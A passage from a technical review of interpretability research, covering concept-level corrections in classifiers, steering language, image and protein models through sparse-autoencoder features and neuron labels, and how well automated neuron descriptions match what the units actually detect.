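
where a larger λ follows the expert more closely. If both terms are squared and λ is 4, the reading in the example falls to 0.4 instead of 0.

The later layers then recompute the answer from z′, but it may not change. Suppose the final score is r · z. If r = (1, 0.5), the correction lowers the score from 2.5 to 0.5. If r = (0.8, −0.6), the score stays at 1.0 because r is at right angles to w. In that network, the probe can detect the concept even though the network doesn't use it for this answer.

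### Does the network follow the correction?

Laguna and colleagues measure how well a network responds to a correction by subtracting the prediction loss after the correction from the loss before it, then averaging over many cases. They call this measure intervenability. With the usual logarithmic loss, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.8 counts as a gain of 0.69.

They then fine-tuned the networks to respond better. They edited the activations to match the true concept values and trained the later layers to give the right answer from the edited activations. The layers that compute z stayed frozen. The researchers plotted the effects of correcting more and more concepts, with these outcomes:

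| Data | Untuned network | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, all relevant concepts listed | Improved, but less than a concept bottleneck | Improved about as much as a concept bottleneck |
| Artificial data, some concepts missing | Improved | Improved more |
| Animal photographs | Improved | Did better than a concept bottleneck |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object, with concept labels from CLIP | Improved | Improved more |
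| Chest X-rays, two collections | Did not improve | Improved, and did better than a concept bottleneck |

Untuned networks therefore responded in four of the six cases, but not on the medical images, where an expert would be most useful. The task there was to decide whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were specific findings such as a fracture. A doctor who marks a fracture has practically answered the question, yet this did not help the untuned networks.

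Laguna and colleagues suggest that the untuned network relied less on these concepts, as in the example where r is at right angles to w. The main reason is probably not that the probe read the concepts poorly. On one X-ray collection, its average AUROC for the concepts was 0.743, against 0.744 for a concept bottleneck, although a second measure favoured the bottleneck.

Fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy much when nobody intervened. AUROC for the final answer rose from 0.789 to 0.808 on that X-ray collection and fell from 0.879 to 0.873 on the small photographs. The researchers also fine-tuned networks on the same images in two other ways, which helped less or did harm, so the extra training data alone don't explain the improvement. But this remedy requires images with concept labels and more training, even though it keeps the earlier layers frozen.

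### Corrections in sentences

Overwriting a score still requires someone to translate the expert's sentence into a concept and a value. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the readout with a frozen language model. An image model lists the concepts it detects, and the language model uses worked examples and class descriptions to pick a class from a few candidates.

In one example, the image model wrongly listed a black eye and a black bill, and the language model predicted "rhinoceros auklet" instead of "crested auklet". The researchers show three messages that each correct the answer. The first gives the right colours of the eye and bill. The second adds a detail missing from the listed concepts, a feather that arches forward from the head. The third is an instruction to compare all the concepts with the examples instead of relying on one or two.

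This method is the closest of these to free-form explanation, and the only one that accepts a concept nobody listed in advance. However, the sentence changes the language model's input, not the image model's activations, so the method is a form of prompting for the second half of the system.

The larger tests also made the corrections easier than they would be in practice. On six datasets without concept labels, a second language model simulated the user and edited one concept at a time. Within five edits, accuracy exceeded that of concept bottlenecks trained on all the data. But the simulated user had access to the correct class and could choose edits that favored it, while an expert who already knew the class would not need to correct the concepts.

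*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes adding the top concept of the true class to an image's caption, which a frozen text classifier then reads. For the 20 flower classes misclassified most often, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a useful control, which raises the same number of concept scores per image but shuffles the concepts. This control tests whether the concepts' meaning matters, but not whether someone who didn't know the true class would pick the right concepts.

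### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts also misjudge concepts. In the bird experiment, Koh and colleagues replaced the annotators' inconsistent labels with the majority view for each species. They note that their results are optimistic because they assume an expert who never errs.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections from less reliable experts on pictures of imaginary robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they are. It compared perfect corrections with those from a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and from a language model that looked at the picture. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck that had all the relevant concepts.

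| Source of corrections | None | Up to one concept | Up to three | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The fallible expert helped most by correcting only one concept, probably because overwriting a score helps when the expert is more reliable than the detector for that concept. The detector for knees was no better than chance, so an expert who was right 80% of the time improved on it. The same expert would introduce mistakes by overwriting a detector that is right 95% of the time. Even with a single correction, the bottleneck only roughly matched an ordinary network without concepts, which reached 88%.

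The language model was also right about roughly 80% of the concepts, but its mistakes were concentrated on knees. Across two sets of concepts, it recovered 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the simulated expert recovered 42%. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the gains swapped too. An expert's average accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy on the concepts the network gets wrong.

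The model's training affects how much harm a mistake does. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that deliberately inserting a few wrong concept values did little harm to models trained on accurate concept labels, but much more to models trained on noisy labels.

One response, used by Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, is to train each concept detector either to make a prediction or to refer the question to a person. The training accounts for how often the person is right and penalizes referrals. For one sparrow photograph, the system referred only five of 112 concepts, including features that grass or the bird's pose partly hid. Over the whole bird collection, though, referring concepts to simulated people with realistic uncertainty about them gave no clear advantage over never referring any, and referral helps little if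 the person finds the same features hard to see.

### Right corrections that lower accuracy

Accurate corrections can also fail. When Skirzyński and colleagues used CLIP to label the concepts for training, replacing the model's scores with the true values reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. They then rounded each of the model's own scores to "present" or "absent", and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The readout had been using information in the exact scores. Scores of 0.62 and 0.91 both mean "present", for example, but the difference between them may help identify the robot's type. Any correction destroys that information. This is a serious problem for steering with free-form words, because automatic labelling makes it possible to cover many concepts with little effort.

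An expert also can't correct a concept that the model lacks. In another test, the concept list covered six of the ten foot shapes, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. With every listed concept corrected, accuracy was 92% on robots with one of the six listed shapes and 77% on the rest.

Lasting edits can make later corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues constrained the weight on knees so that it became zero, as someone might do after noticing that the knee detector was unreliable. Accuracy without corrections improved, but correcting every concept then added only one or two percentage points instead of about eight. With the weight at zero, the detector's mistakes about knees no longer affected the prediction, but neither did an expert's correct answer.

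## Can descriptions select what to change in a generative model?

A generative model produces new content, such as a paragraph, a picture or a protein sequence. An expert who comments on its output often wants more or less of some quality. For example, a paediatrician testing a model that writes leaflets for parents might complain that the leaflets use too much medical jargon.

To act on an expert's comment without retraining the model, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, though some use the model's own neurons. A language model then writes a short description of each feature or neuron, such as "technical medical terms", based on what activates it most strongly. When a user types a phrase, a program finds the closest descriptions and raises or lowers the matching features while the model generates its output.

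Finding and describing the features takes most of the computing, but it needs to be done only once per model. The search compares the user's words with these descriptions, not with the network itself, so its results depend on how accurate the descriptions are.

### How steering changes the next word

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a sum of features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also keep track of the part it misses. With h for the activation vector, their equation is

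h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

where f₁ is the activation of feature 1, d₁ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the error. Raising one feature's activation by a, and leaving everything else alone, gives the usual steering formula:

h′ = h + a·d

A negative a weakens the feature, and a = −f switches it off.

Suppose the leaflet model is choosing between "fever" and "pyrexia", the medical term for it. The model scores each word by taking the dot product of h with that word's readout weights. After softmax, the odds of one word against another are e raised to the difference between their scores. In this invented example, h = (3, 0.5), and the readout weights are (0.5, 1.5) for "fever" and (1, 0.5) for "pyrexia". A feature described as "plain language for parents" has the direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

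| Strength a | Score of "fever" | Score of "pyrexia" | Odds of "fever" against "pyrexia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.75 | 1.25 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 7.25 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 14.25 | 11.25 | 20 |

Each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of "fever" over "pyrexia" by about 1.65, because the direction adds 1.5 to the score of "fever" and 1.0 to that of "pyrexia". Since both scores rise, other words become less likely, so strong steering can make the text ungrammatical. For example, if "the" has a score of 4 that the direction doesn't affect, it is the most likely of the three words at a = 0 but has almost no chance at a = 8, even where the sentence needs it.

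The calculation is exact only if the program edits the activations just before the readout. Edits in earlier layers usually require trial and error to find a suitable strength.

### Searching for a feature or computing a direction

The formula works for any direction d, including one that nobody has described. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) computes directions for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy from differences in a model's activations. It uses these directions in an interface that helps people anticipate how a chatbot they are designing will behave.

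The paediatrician could get a direction for jargon in a similar way, by subtracting the model's average activations on ten plain leaflets from its average on ten full of jargon. This method needs examples instead of a sparse autoencoder and a library of descriptions. For a language model, examples are easy to get because the user or another model can write them.

The resulting direction includes everything that differs between the two sets. If the plain leaflets are also shorter, steering towards plain language may shorten the text. A feature from a library is easier to check, just as a single unit is easier to check in a classifier. But the library may not have a feature for jargon.

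Features found for steering can also turn out to be easy to interpret. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLens*, examined neurons that a steering method had identified for concepts such as "cat", and found that they organise concepts much as people do. (The "experts" in the title are neurons.)

### Designing proteins from neuron labels

In *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025) tried using descriptions to steer ESM-2, a family of models trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences.

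The researchers labelled the models' own neurons instead of training a sparse autoencoder. For each neuron, they found the proteins that activated it most strongly among 500,000 from a public database. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, generated several one-sentence descriptions of the neuron from the database's notes on those proteins. A second model used each description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the neuron. The researchers kept the description whose predictions best matched the real activations.

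A language model selected neurons for a requested trait by answering "true" or "false" to whether a neuron with a given label would be useful. The program then started from a random sequence, hid some of its amino acids, and ran ESM-2 with the selected neurons' activations altered. It filled the gaps according to ESM-2's new probabilities and repeated the process, keeping the sequence with the highest activation.

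The researchers steered two models. In the larger one, they multiplied each selected activation by 10 and added 3. An activation of 0.5 therefore becomes 8, which corresponds to a = 7.5 in the steering formula. In the smaller one, they multiplied by 200 and added 10, so a strength that works in one model may not work in another.

The method worked best for simple properties. The researchers steered towards high and low values of molecular weight, an instability index and the GRAVY score, which measures how strongly a protein repels water. The "high" and "low" runs diverged on all three properties, while steering randomly chosen neurons without a biological label had no consistent effect. The labels therefore contained some information about what the neurons do.

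Reversing the edit did not reliably reverse its effect. With negative multipliers, the GRAVY score moved in the opposite direction, but the instability index showed no clear trend. Reversing either the "high" or the "low" neurons increased molecular weight. Decreasing a property may therefore require changing different neurons than increasing it.

Structures were harder to produce. Steering towards alpha helices, a common spiral shape, gave a protein with five predicted helices covering 34% of its length, but also three stretches of a different structure. The paper's abstract presents zinc fingers, small folds that can bind a zinc ion, as a motif the method can produce, but only one of the 100 generated sequences had a fully correct zinc finger pattern. That pattern is two cysteines two to four places apart, then twelve other amino acids, then two histidines three to five places apart.

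One success in 100 is weak evidence. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, a random sequence of 100 amino acids would contain this pattern about 0.4% of the time, so 100 such sequences would have roughly a one-in-three chance of including at least one match. Cysteine and histidine are rarer than that in natural proteins, so chance is a less likely explanation if the generated sequences have natural proportions. Running the same test with randomly chosen neurons would help determine whether the success was due to chance. Several other sequences are slightly encouraging because their cysteines were arranged much as they are in related structures.

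Banerjee and colleagues judged all these results with software and reported no laboratory test or assessment by a biologist. The edits controlled individual properties but did not produce a usable protein. The team's own calculations suggest that essentially none of the proteins would fold. The three they analysed in detail had estimated folding energies of about 100 to 172 kcal/mol, compared with a typical 5 to 15.

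### Adding concepts that the features lack

A search can only return features that exist. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured how often a large library lacks the feature being searched for. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and labelled each feature with CLIP-Dissect.

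To test whether a feature could steer LLaVA, researchers set the feature to a high value, gave the model a blank white picture, and asked for one word describing the picture. They measured how close the answer was to the feature's label. Only 18.84% of features scored above average on both this test and a measure of how well the label fitted the feature. About 17% would have done so if the two scores were unrelated.

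"Above average" is an arbitrary cut-off. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead required features to steer better than the average ordinary neuron in the image encoder, the share rose to 29%.

Of 1,197 common visual concepts, 96% appeared as the label of at least one feature. The share fell to 73% and 55% on two larger lists related to ImageNet, the source of the training pictures, and to 28% on a list of 20,000 common English words. These figures are only a rough guide. Each feature gets one label, so "couch" may look absent because "sofa" always fits slightly better. A concept can also count as present when its match is poor, because CLIP-Dissect always assigns the best label available.

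To add missing concepts, the researchers first deleted the features with the worst combined scores and kept about 30,000. They then added a concept bottleneck with one new feature for each concept that the user had listed and the remaining features lacked. Three goals guided the training of the new features:

- With the old features, they should reproduce LLaVA's original image activations.
- Their values should match CLIP's judgement of which concepts each picture shows.
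- After the features have rebuilt the activations, the same concepts should still be detectable in them, so that changing a feature changes what LLaVA receives.

LLaVA and the remaining old features stay frozen, and nobody has to label any pictures. But adding another concept later requires another training run, and the one in the paper took 110,000 steps.

On one version of LLaVA, average steerability rose from 0.198 to 0.261 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a second version it rose from 0.179 to 0.192, and on an image generator from 0.642 to 0.659. Separate scores for each group of features in the first version show where its gain came from:

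| Features | How well the label fits | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original features deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Original features kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New features for listed concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |

Deleting weak features raised the average without improving the remaining ones. The new features steered better than a typical original feature but worse than the ones the researchers kept. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the new features had to cover harder concepts, because the old ones already covered the easy ones. Some new features worked well. Raising the "ticket" feature made LLaVA answer "a ticket", for example, but raising the "canine" feature failed, and the model answered "computer".

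Success in one model also barely predicted success in the other. For 1,329 concepts added to both LLaVA and the image generator, the correlation between the two steerability scores was 0.06. The two systems used different versions of CLIP, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

No domain expert took part. The "user's" concepts came from an existing ImageNet list, and programs computed all the scores. No experiment tested whether a person with a specific complaint could use the new features to fix the problem.

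### Starting from the features that matter

A user can start with the features that were active when the model produced a particular answer, instead of searching the whole library. Monitor, an interface that the research lab Transluce released in 2024, lets users inspect a language model's neurons alongside their descriptions and edit groups of them, such as those associated with a misleading cue. In *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented it as a way to investigate puzzling behaviour, including mistakes about whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. A user who suspects that the model is treating 9.11 as a date could look for active neurons described as responding to dates and switch them off.

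Steinhardt reports that models with only 8 billion parameters described neurons as well as people do, or slightly better. That comparison doesn't show how well the edits work.

Marks and colleagues measured the effect of edits directly, with a method called SHIFT. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to decide from a short biography whether a person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They wanted to remove this cue without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

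They first estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answers. The effect of feature i is

m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x)

where m is the prediction loss on biography x. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so a program estimates the effect from the gradient. If the feature's activation is 2 and raising it by one unit would lower the loss by 0.4, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.8. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that combines gradients at ten points between the actual activation and zero.

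This left 67 features, few enough for the researchers to inspect themselves. For each one, they looked at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off, rather than at a description written by a language model. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, and set these features to zero.

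The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "gender" shows how often the classifier would have been right if its task had been to identify the person's gender. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% on this measure.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
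| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by reading (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Without further training, SHIFT closed about 86% of the gap in profession accuracy between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data, and about 76% of the gap for the worst group. After further training on the biased biographies, it matched the balanced classifier in profession accuracy and came within three points of it on the worst group.

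The gender score fell slightly with the further training, from 54.0% to 52.0%, so the cue did not come back. The edit had probably removed most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use.

The researchers' judgement was at least as useful as the gender labels, since choosing 55 features with the help of those labels gave the same accuracy on profession and lower accuracy on the worst group. Sparse features also mattered. The researchers planned to repeat the exercise with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

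This is the strongest result for editing features by their meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, still uses SHIFT to illustrate how a person can remove an unwanted cue. But the conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted a cue that anyone could recognise, as in several of the image tests, and had only 67 features to read. A larger model or a more technical task could involve many more features, with meanings that only a specialist would understand.

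The test also used a generative model as a classifier, so its success doesn't show that the model could still write good biographies with the 55 features removed. The researchers didn't test whether searching the descriptions for "gender" would have found the same features. A search might miss some of them if their descriptions mentioned only first names or family life.

### Tools for the public

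Goodfire, an interpretability company, once offered description-based steering as a service. In 2024, its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* argued that changing a feature was as easy as testing a new prompt and allowed finer control. Its main quantitative example charted how the length of a model's answers changed as the company strengthened a feature for conciseness. The company recommended fine-tuning for adding new knowledge, because steering can only use what the model has already learnt.

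According to a notice added to the page in February 2026, which gives no reason, the demonstration interface and the API, which let other programs use the service, "have been deprecated". The features are still available because Goodfire had released the sparse autoencoders behind the service for two Llama models, as it describes in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. It also released a sparse autoencoder for an image generator and a tool for painting with the generator's features.

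The main public alternative is Neuronpedia, an open-source site that hosts Goodfire's features for the larger Llama model, along with many other features. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions for descriptions that closely match a phrase, then use the ones they choose to change the model's behaviour. In October 2026 the site was still adding tools, and its collection included features for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

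Neuronpedia can also search without descriptions, by running a user's text through a model and listing the features the text activates most. Lin (2025) introduced an option to sort the results by token (a word or part of a word). The paediatrician could paste in a leaflet and see which features are active at "pyrexia", which may work better than guessing how someone described the feature.

These tools need access to a model's activations, so the models on Neuronpedia have public weights. Users of a commercial chatbot can't steer it this way unless the provider offers the option. Simpler methods may also work better, since the AxBench study reports that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering.

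### From a comment to an edit

With all these tools, the user still has to turn a complaint into a search and decide what to do with the results. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, proposes giving that job to an AI agent. In its example, a GP corrects a model in ordinary language. The agent guesses which internal components encode the faulty assumption, uses interpretability tools to locate the features or neurons responsible, and chooses between editing methods. The proposal is close to what an expert would want, but the paper is a research plan and reports no results.

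A newer technique might avoid the need to search a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one module to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation. In principle, a user could change "writing for doctors" to "writing for parents" in the text and use the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two versions as the direction d.

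Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that training rewards the two modules for accurately reconstructing the original activation. This doesn't guarantee that a small change to the text will change the activation only as the user intended.

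## Do internal detectors respond to what their labels say?

An expert who types "ruler" can find a unit only through its label, which a program usually writes from a few inputs. To check the label, a researcher asks a person or a second model to predict, from the label alone, which inputs will activate the unit, using inputs that weren't used to write the label. The researcher then compares the predictions with the real activations.

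The comparison can reveal false alarms and misses. In a false alarm, the unit is active but the concept is absent, so switching the unit off also removes the network's response to something else. In a miss, the concept is present but the unit is inactive, so switching the unit off changes nothing for that input.

### Why a sensitive detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose rulers appear in 1% of photographs. A detector is active on 95% of those and on 2% of the rest. For 10,000 photographs, that gives:

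| | Ruler | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector active | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Detector inactive | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 activations (about 32%) are correct. The detector makes a mistake on 2% of the photographs without a ruler, but these outnumber the photographs with one 99 to 1. For 90% of its activations to be correct, that error rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

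The result depends on the photographs as well as the detector. If rulers appeared in 10% of them, the same detector would be right 84% of the time it was active. A label can therefore pass a test on a collection with many rulers and do badly in ordinary use. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a detector that was never active would classify 99% of the photographs correctly, compared with 98% for this one.

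### What the strongest activations leave out

The usual labeling method can hide all 198 false alarms. Suppose the detector's activation is between 5 and 10 for rulers, and between 1 and 4 for hairs and dark edges. SemanticLens normally uses the 30 strongest activations, which here all come from rulers. A program given only those 30 photographs will write "ruler", and a person who checks the label against the same 30 will agree.

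The weak activations matter if a program switches the unit off everywhere or sets its readout weight to zero, because either edit removes their effect too. A program could leave them alone by editing the unit only when its activation is above 4.5.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect in an ImageNet classifier comes from the photographs that activate it most. They switched off units one at a time and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, compared with the 0.2% expected if every photograph mattered equally. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

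The strongest activations therefore matter more than average, but there are too few of them to account for most of a unit's effect. MILAN's 15 images would cover about 0.26% of it. These percentages may understate how much strong activations matter to any particular answer, because the measure adds up every change in the output, and thousands of tiny changes can outweigh a few large ones.

### Units that respond to several things

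A unit's weaker activations can come from something different from what activates it most strongly. In the same classifier, unit 136 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs. Methods that use only the strongest activations miss the dogs. Unit 140 is less of a problem because it responds to birds throughout its activation range, though to different kinds at different strengths.

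Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, looked for labels that could describe such mixtures. They studied the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes, using pictures in which people had marked every object, part and colour. For each of the 512 units, they kept the strongest 0.5% of its activations and compared the active regions with the marked ones. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one is true.

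A program started with the best single concepts for a unit, such as "water". It then combined these with other concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. For one unit, it produced "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average intersection over union (IoU) from 0.059 to 0.099.

Longer labels are clearly better, but 0.099 is still low. If a unit and its label each covered 100 pixels, they would share only about 18. The score is low partly because of the 0.5% cut-off: a concept that covers 5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1, even if every active pixel falls inside it.

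The longer labels also corrected some misleading short ones. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", but the unit responds to sports fields other than football fields. An expert who searched for "tennis court" would not have found the unit under its short label.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their longer labels by hand. They judged that 69% had learnt a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. For about a third of the meaningful units, the words in the label seemed unrelated even though the unit's behaviour made sense. One was active for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. The collection had no label for vertical rails, so the program listed objects that have them. Some units that seem to respond to a jumble of things may therefore be responding to a shared feature that the collection has no label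 for.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit with a weighted sum instead of a logical formula. An invented label for a unit like 136 could be

0.8 × P(snow) + 0.3 × P(dog)

where P is the probability that the picture shows the concept. The predicted activation is 0.8 for a skier on snow, 0.3 for a dog on grass and 1.1 for a dog on snow. To find real labels, a program estimates these probabilities with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. It then fits the weights to a unit's whole range of activations, using at most ten concepts.

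Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on 10,000 photographs that the program had not used for fitting. They used a second version of SigLIP to identify the concepts in each photograph, then compared the activations predicted from the label with the real ones. On the late layer they studied, the average correlation was 0.38 for the weighted sums, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. The weighted sums doubled the best earlier score, but a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation.

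A stricter test replaces the unit's activations with those predicted from its label and measures the damage to the classifier's output. A score of 0 means the label does no better than always predicting the unit's average activation, and 1 means the replacement does no damage. The weighted sums scored 0.073 and the older methods about 0.02 or less. The model making the predictions may partly explain the low scores, but Oikarinen and Weng believe that many units have no short description.

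### Descriptions of language-model neurons

Programs have described far more neurons in language models than in image classifiers. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. They scored each description by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then correlating the predictions with the real activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the best descriptions, all scoring at least 0.8. (This Huang is not the first author of *LG-CAV*.) For each description, they asked another language model for 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. They also searched ordinary text for words that activated the neuron and judged whether those words fitted the description.

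On average, words that fitted the description activated the neuron 64% of the time. Of the words that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the description. The corresponding figures for the invented ruler detector are 95% and 32%. The 50% may be higher than it would be in ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately included many words that fitted the description.

One neuron described as "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another neuron, described as "color-related words", responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta".

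The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real ones carry a lot of information. But across these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

The reason is probably how Bills and colleagues chose their test passages. They scored each description on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to one of the two years it names.

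A concept may be spread over several neurons, which would make testing one at a time unfair. Huang and colleagues therefore fitted a linear classifier to the activations of the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions. F1 rose to 0.73, but the same procedure with 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so the descriptions contributed little once the classifier had several neurons and labelled examples to learn from.

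These tests show what activates a neuron, not what effect the neuron has on the model's output, which requires changing the neuron.

### Scores that can't detect a bad label

A later paper by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), compares 18 ways to score a label. In one example, a unit is active for pets, and the test set has six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

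| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Showing people a unit's strongest activations and asking whether they fit the label measures only the first column, where "animal" scores as high as "pet". Generating pictures from a label and checking whether they activate the unit measures something closer to the second column, where "dog" and "cat" also get perfect scores. IoU is the only measure in the table that gives "pet" alone the highest score.

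The researchers turned this into two checks that any scoring method should pass. One makes a correct label too narrow by removing a random half of the inputs that fit it. The other makes it too broad by adding as many random inputs as already fit. The score should fall each time, even if only by 0.001. Only five of the 18 methods passed both checks in more than 90% of cases: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, a measure suited to rare concepts.

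Rare concepts explain most of the failures. If a concept appears in five of 10,000 inputs and the label on a perfect detector for it wrongly includes five more, the detector's accuracy falls from 100% to 99.95%, a drop too small to count, while its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. AUROC has the same problem. The ruler detector has an AUROC of 0.965 but an F1 of 0.48 and an IoU of 0.32. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, nearly every method detected when a label was too broad.

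Mixing the strongest activations with random inputs, as Bills and colleagues did, also made correlation less reliable at detecting overly broad labels. It detected them almost every time when the researchers sampled inputs evenly, but only about 60% of the time with the mixed sample. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why high scores from GPT-4 coincided with low F1 scores.

Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, because each covers only one kind of mistake. The researchers also tested the methods on units whose meaning they already knew, such as the outputs of a classifier, and measured how reliably correct labels scored above incorrect ones. A perfect method would score 1. Correlation did best, with 0.88, while looking only at the strongest activations scored 0.67. F1 and IoU both scored 0.81, only slightly more than a few methods that had failed a check.

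### Features that miss cases

Sparse autoencoders should help with units like 136, but they can also miss cases in a new way. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive for "short". A feature for that specific word was active instead and carried the information about the first letter.

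This follows from how sparse autoencoders learn. Training rewards them for rebuilding the model's activations with as little feature activity as possible. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation for the word is s + t. The autoencoder can rebuild this in two ways:

| Features used | Directions | Features active | Total activation |
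|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | s and t | 2 | 2 |
| "Short" alone | (s + t)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the second uses less activity, so training favours it. The "starts with S" feature then learns to activate for S words except "short". Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and reproduced it with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the more specific feature absorbed the general one.

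They confirmed that the same thing had happened in Gemma. The "short" feature had a large effect when the model had to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared after they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature.

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that allowed fewer active features. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where one feature clearly took over from another. Allowing more features to be active reduced misses but increased false alarms. None of the autoencoders detected first letters as well as a linear classifier trained on labelled words.

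So an expert who switches off a feature called "ruler" could leave "ruler" information inside a more specific feature, perhaps one for rulers lying next to a dark mole. Starting from the features active on a particular input, as Marks and colleagues did with SHIFT, would at least show the expert that feature. But the expert may not be able to tell from its label what it has absorbed, just as the label "short" doesn't suggest that a feature also encodes the letter S.

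Finer features are not always a problem. One dictionary has one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lower-case l, and an expert could select both. Chanin and colleagues hope that autoencoders designed for concepts that contain other concepts will reduce absorption.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

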